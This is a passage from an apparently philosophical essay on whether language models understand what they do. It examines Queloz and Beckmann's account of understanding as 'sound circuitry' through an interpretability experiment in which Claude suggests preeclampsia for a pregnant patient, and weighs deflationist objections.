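The new definition uses a technical term. A combination of features, connections and circuits is *sound* to the extent that it matches, and not by accident, the parts of a subject that matter for a task, and uses that match in a way that would reliably give correct results over a stated range of cases. A model understands what it is doing in a particular case if its output comes from sound circuitry. That requires four things:

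| Condition | What it requires | What the experiment found for the pregnant patient |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The model contains sound circuitry for the task | Features connect her symptoms with preeclampsia, and preeclampsia with other symptoms |
| Recruitment | The case activates it | The features became active although the text didn't name the disease |
| Correct recruitment | The model applies it to the case properly | Pregnancy and blood pressure, two good reasons to suspect preeclampsia, contributed most |
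| Control | It determines the output | Suppressing the preeclampsia group changed the suggestion |

So there is a fairly good case that Claude understood what it was doing when it answered this one prompt. But Queloz and Beckmann conclude only that the connections justify trust for this type of diagnosis in this type of case, because they are specific to one disease.

For anything wider, they distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its hold, which is how reliably the model applies that circuitry and bases its output on it. Patchy performance could come from shallow understanding with a firm hold or from deep understanding with a weak one. Shallow understanding calls for further basic training, while later training may be enough to strengthen a weak hold. If the model has too little space for intermediate work, it may only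 need to write out more steps. In one experiment, a model that had not yet been trained to reason already contained the internal patterns for planning, checking and backtracking. Adding a simple classifier to choose which pattern came next closed most of the gap between that model and a fully trained reasoning model.

Track records still matter under this definition, because soundness includes reliability. To establish that Claude's circuitry for preeclampsia is sound, somebody has to know that it would usually give correct results. A doctor can check its connections one by one against medical textbooks, which list visual disturbances as a sign of preeclampsia. For a disease that nobody understands yet, she would have to see whether the model's suggestions turned out to be right, and so would researchers before they could call its circuitry sound.

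### Does rebuilding the concept vindicate the word?

Suppose a deflationist accepts all four conditions and uses them to decide when to trust a model. Queloz and Beckmann say he has then "effectively conceded the debate", even if he never uses the word "understand", because he has restored the connections that the debate was about.

The doctor's blood-pressure monitor seems to be a counterexample. A working monitor shows 162/98 because it responds to the pressure in the patient's artery. A broken one, stuck at 162/98, shows the same figure and is right only by chance. The doctor needs to know whether the reading follows the patient's blood pressure. According to the first row of the table of accounts, that would be a sign of understanding, yet no one would say she has to decide whether the monitor understands blood pressure.

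A defender can answer that a monitor tracks one quantity, while Claude connects symptoms, diseases and further symptoms, and does so for many diseases. That is a large difference, but it implies that restoring *some* of the connections isn't enough to bring back the concept, so somebody has to say how many are enough. Two people who agreed about which connections Claude has could still disagree about how many are enough, and their dispute would be about the meaning of a word.

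The revised concept also drops connections that the ordinary one has. Under the new definition, a model can understand a task by performing it, even if it can't explain it, and nothing follows about whether the model experiences anything. Some deflationists deny that models understand because they think those connections fail, and Queloz and Beckmann agree that models can often perform a task without being able to explain it. Shanahan had written that nobody could fully trust arguments from a language model alone without reverse-engineering it and finding a mechanism that follows the logic. That is very close to asking for sound circuitry, though he didn't use the word "understand". Queloz and Beckmann's argument succeeds against anyone who thinks all pattern-matching is alike, but against someone like Shanahan it mainly shows that he and they want the same evidence.

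Keeping the old word for the new concept can mislead readers. A doctor who reads that a model "understands preeclampsia" will probably expect it to explain the disease, choose a treatment and notice when a colleague has got the dose wrong. The revised definition doesn't justify these expectations without separate evidence. A note in the model's documentation that it "reliably uses correct links between the signs of preeclampsia" is clumsier but less likely to mislead her. McDermott made the same complaint long ago, but the researchers now have experiments to support part of what the word implies.

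### The three questions

People who say that Claude understood the patient's condition can mean different things. Someone taking the intentional stance means that the description will help predict what Claude says next. Queloz and Beckmann mean that circuitry matching the disease controlled Claude's answer. Cappelen and Dever mean that Claude literally has the mental state. Shanahan would hesitate to use the word, and he is recommending how to talk.

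If they all gave up the word, they could agree about the graph and about the change to decreased appetite. They would still disagree about some facts. They might expect different results if the doctor described the same symptoms in a patient's own rambling words or added a misleading detail about a greasy meal, and they might disagree about whether mental words make doctors too trusting. Experiments could settle both questions. Apart from these and any disagreement about experience, they disagree only about which words to use, and a recommendation about words can be good or bad advice without being true or false of Claude.

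The doctor doesn't need to settle any of this before asking her patient about her eyesight. The question takes a few seconds, and high blood pressure at thirty weeks is reason enough to ask it. To choose a treatment, she would rely on the patient's answer, blood pressure and urine test. The hospital considering the system needs to know its error rate on patients like the hospital's own, and which changes in wording make it less accurate. The developer has the most use for Queloz and Beckmann's proposal. If the model misses preeclampsia in some patients, the developer has to find out which of the four conditions has failed before choosing a repair.
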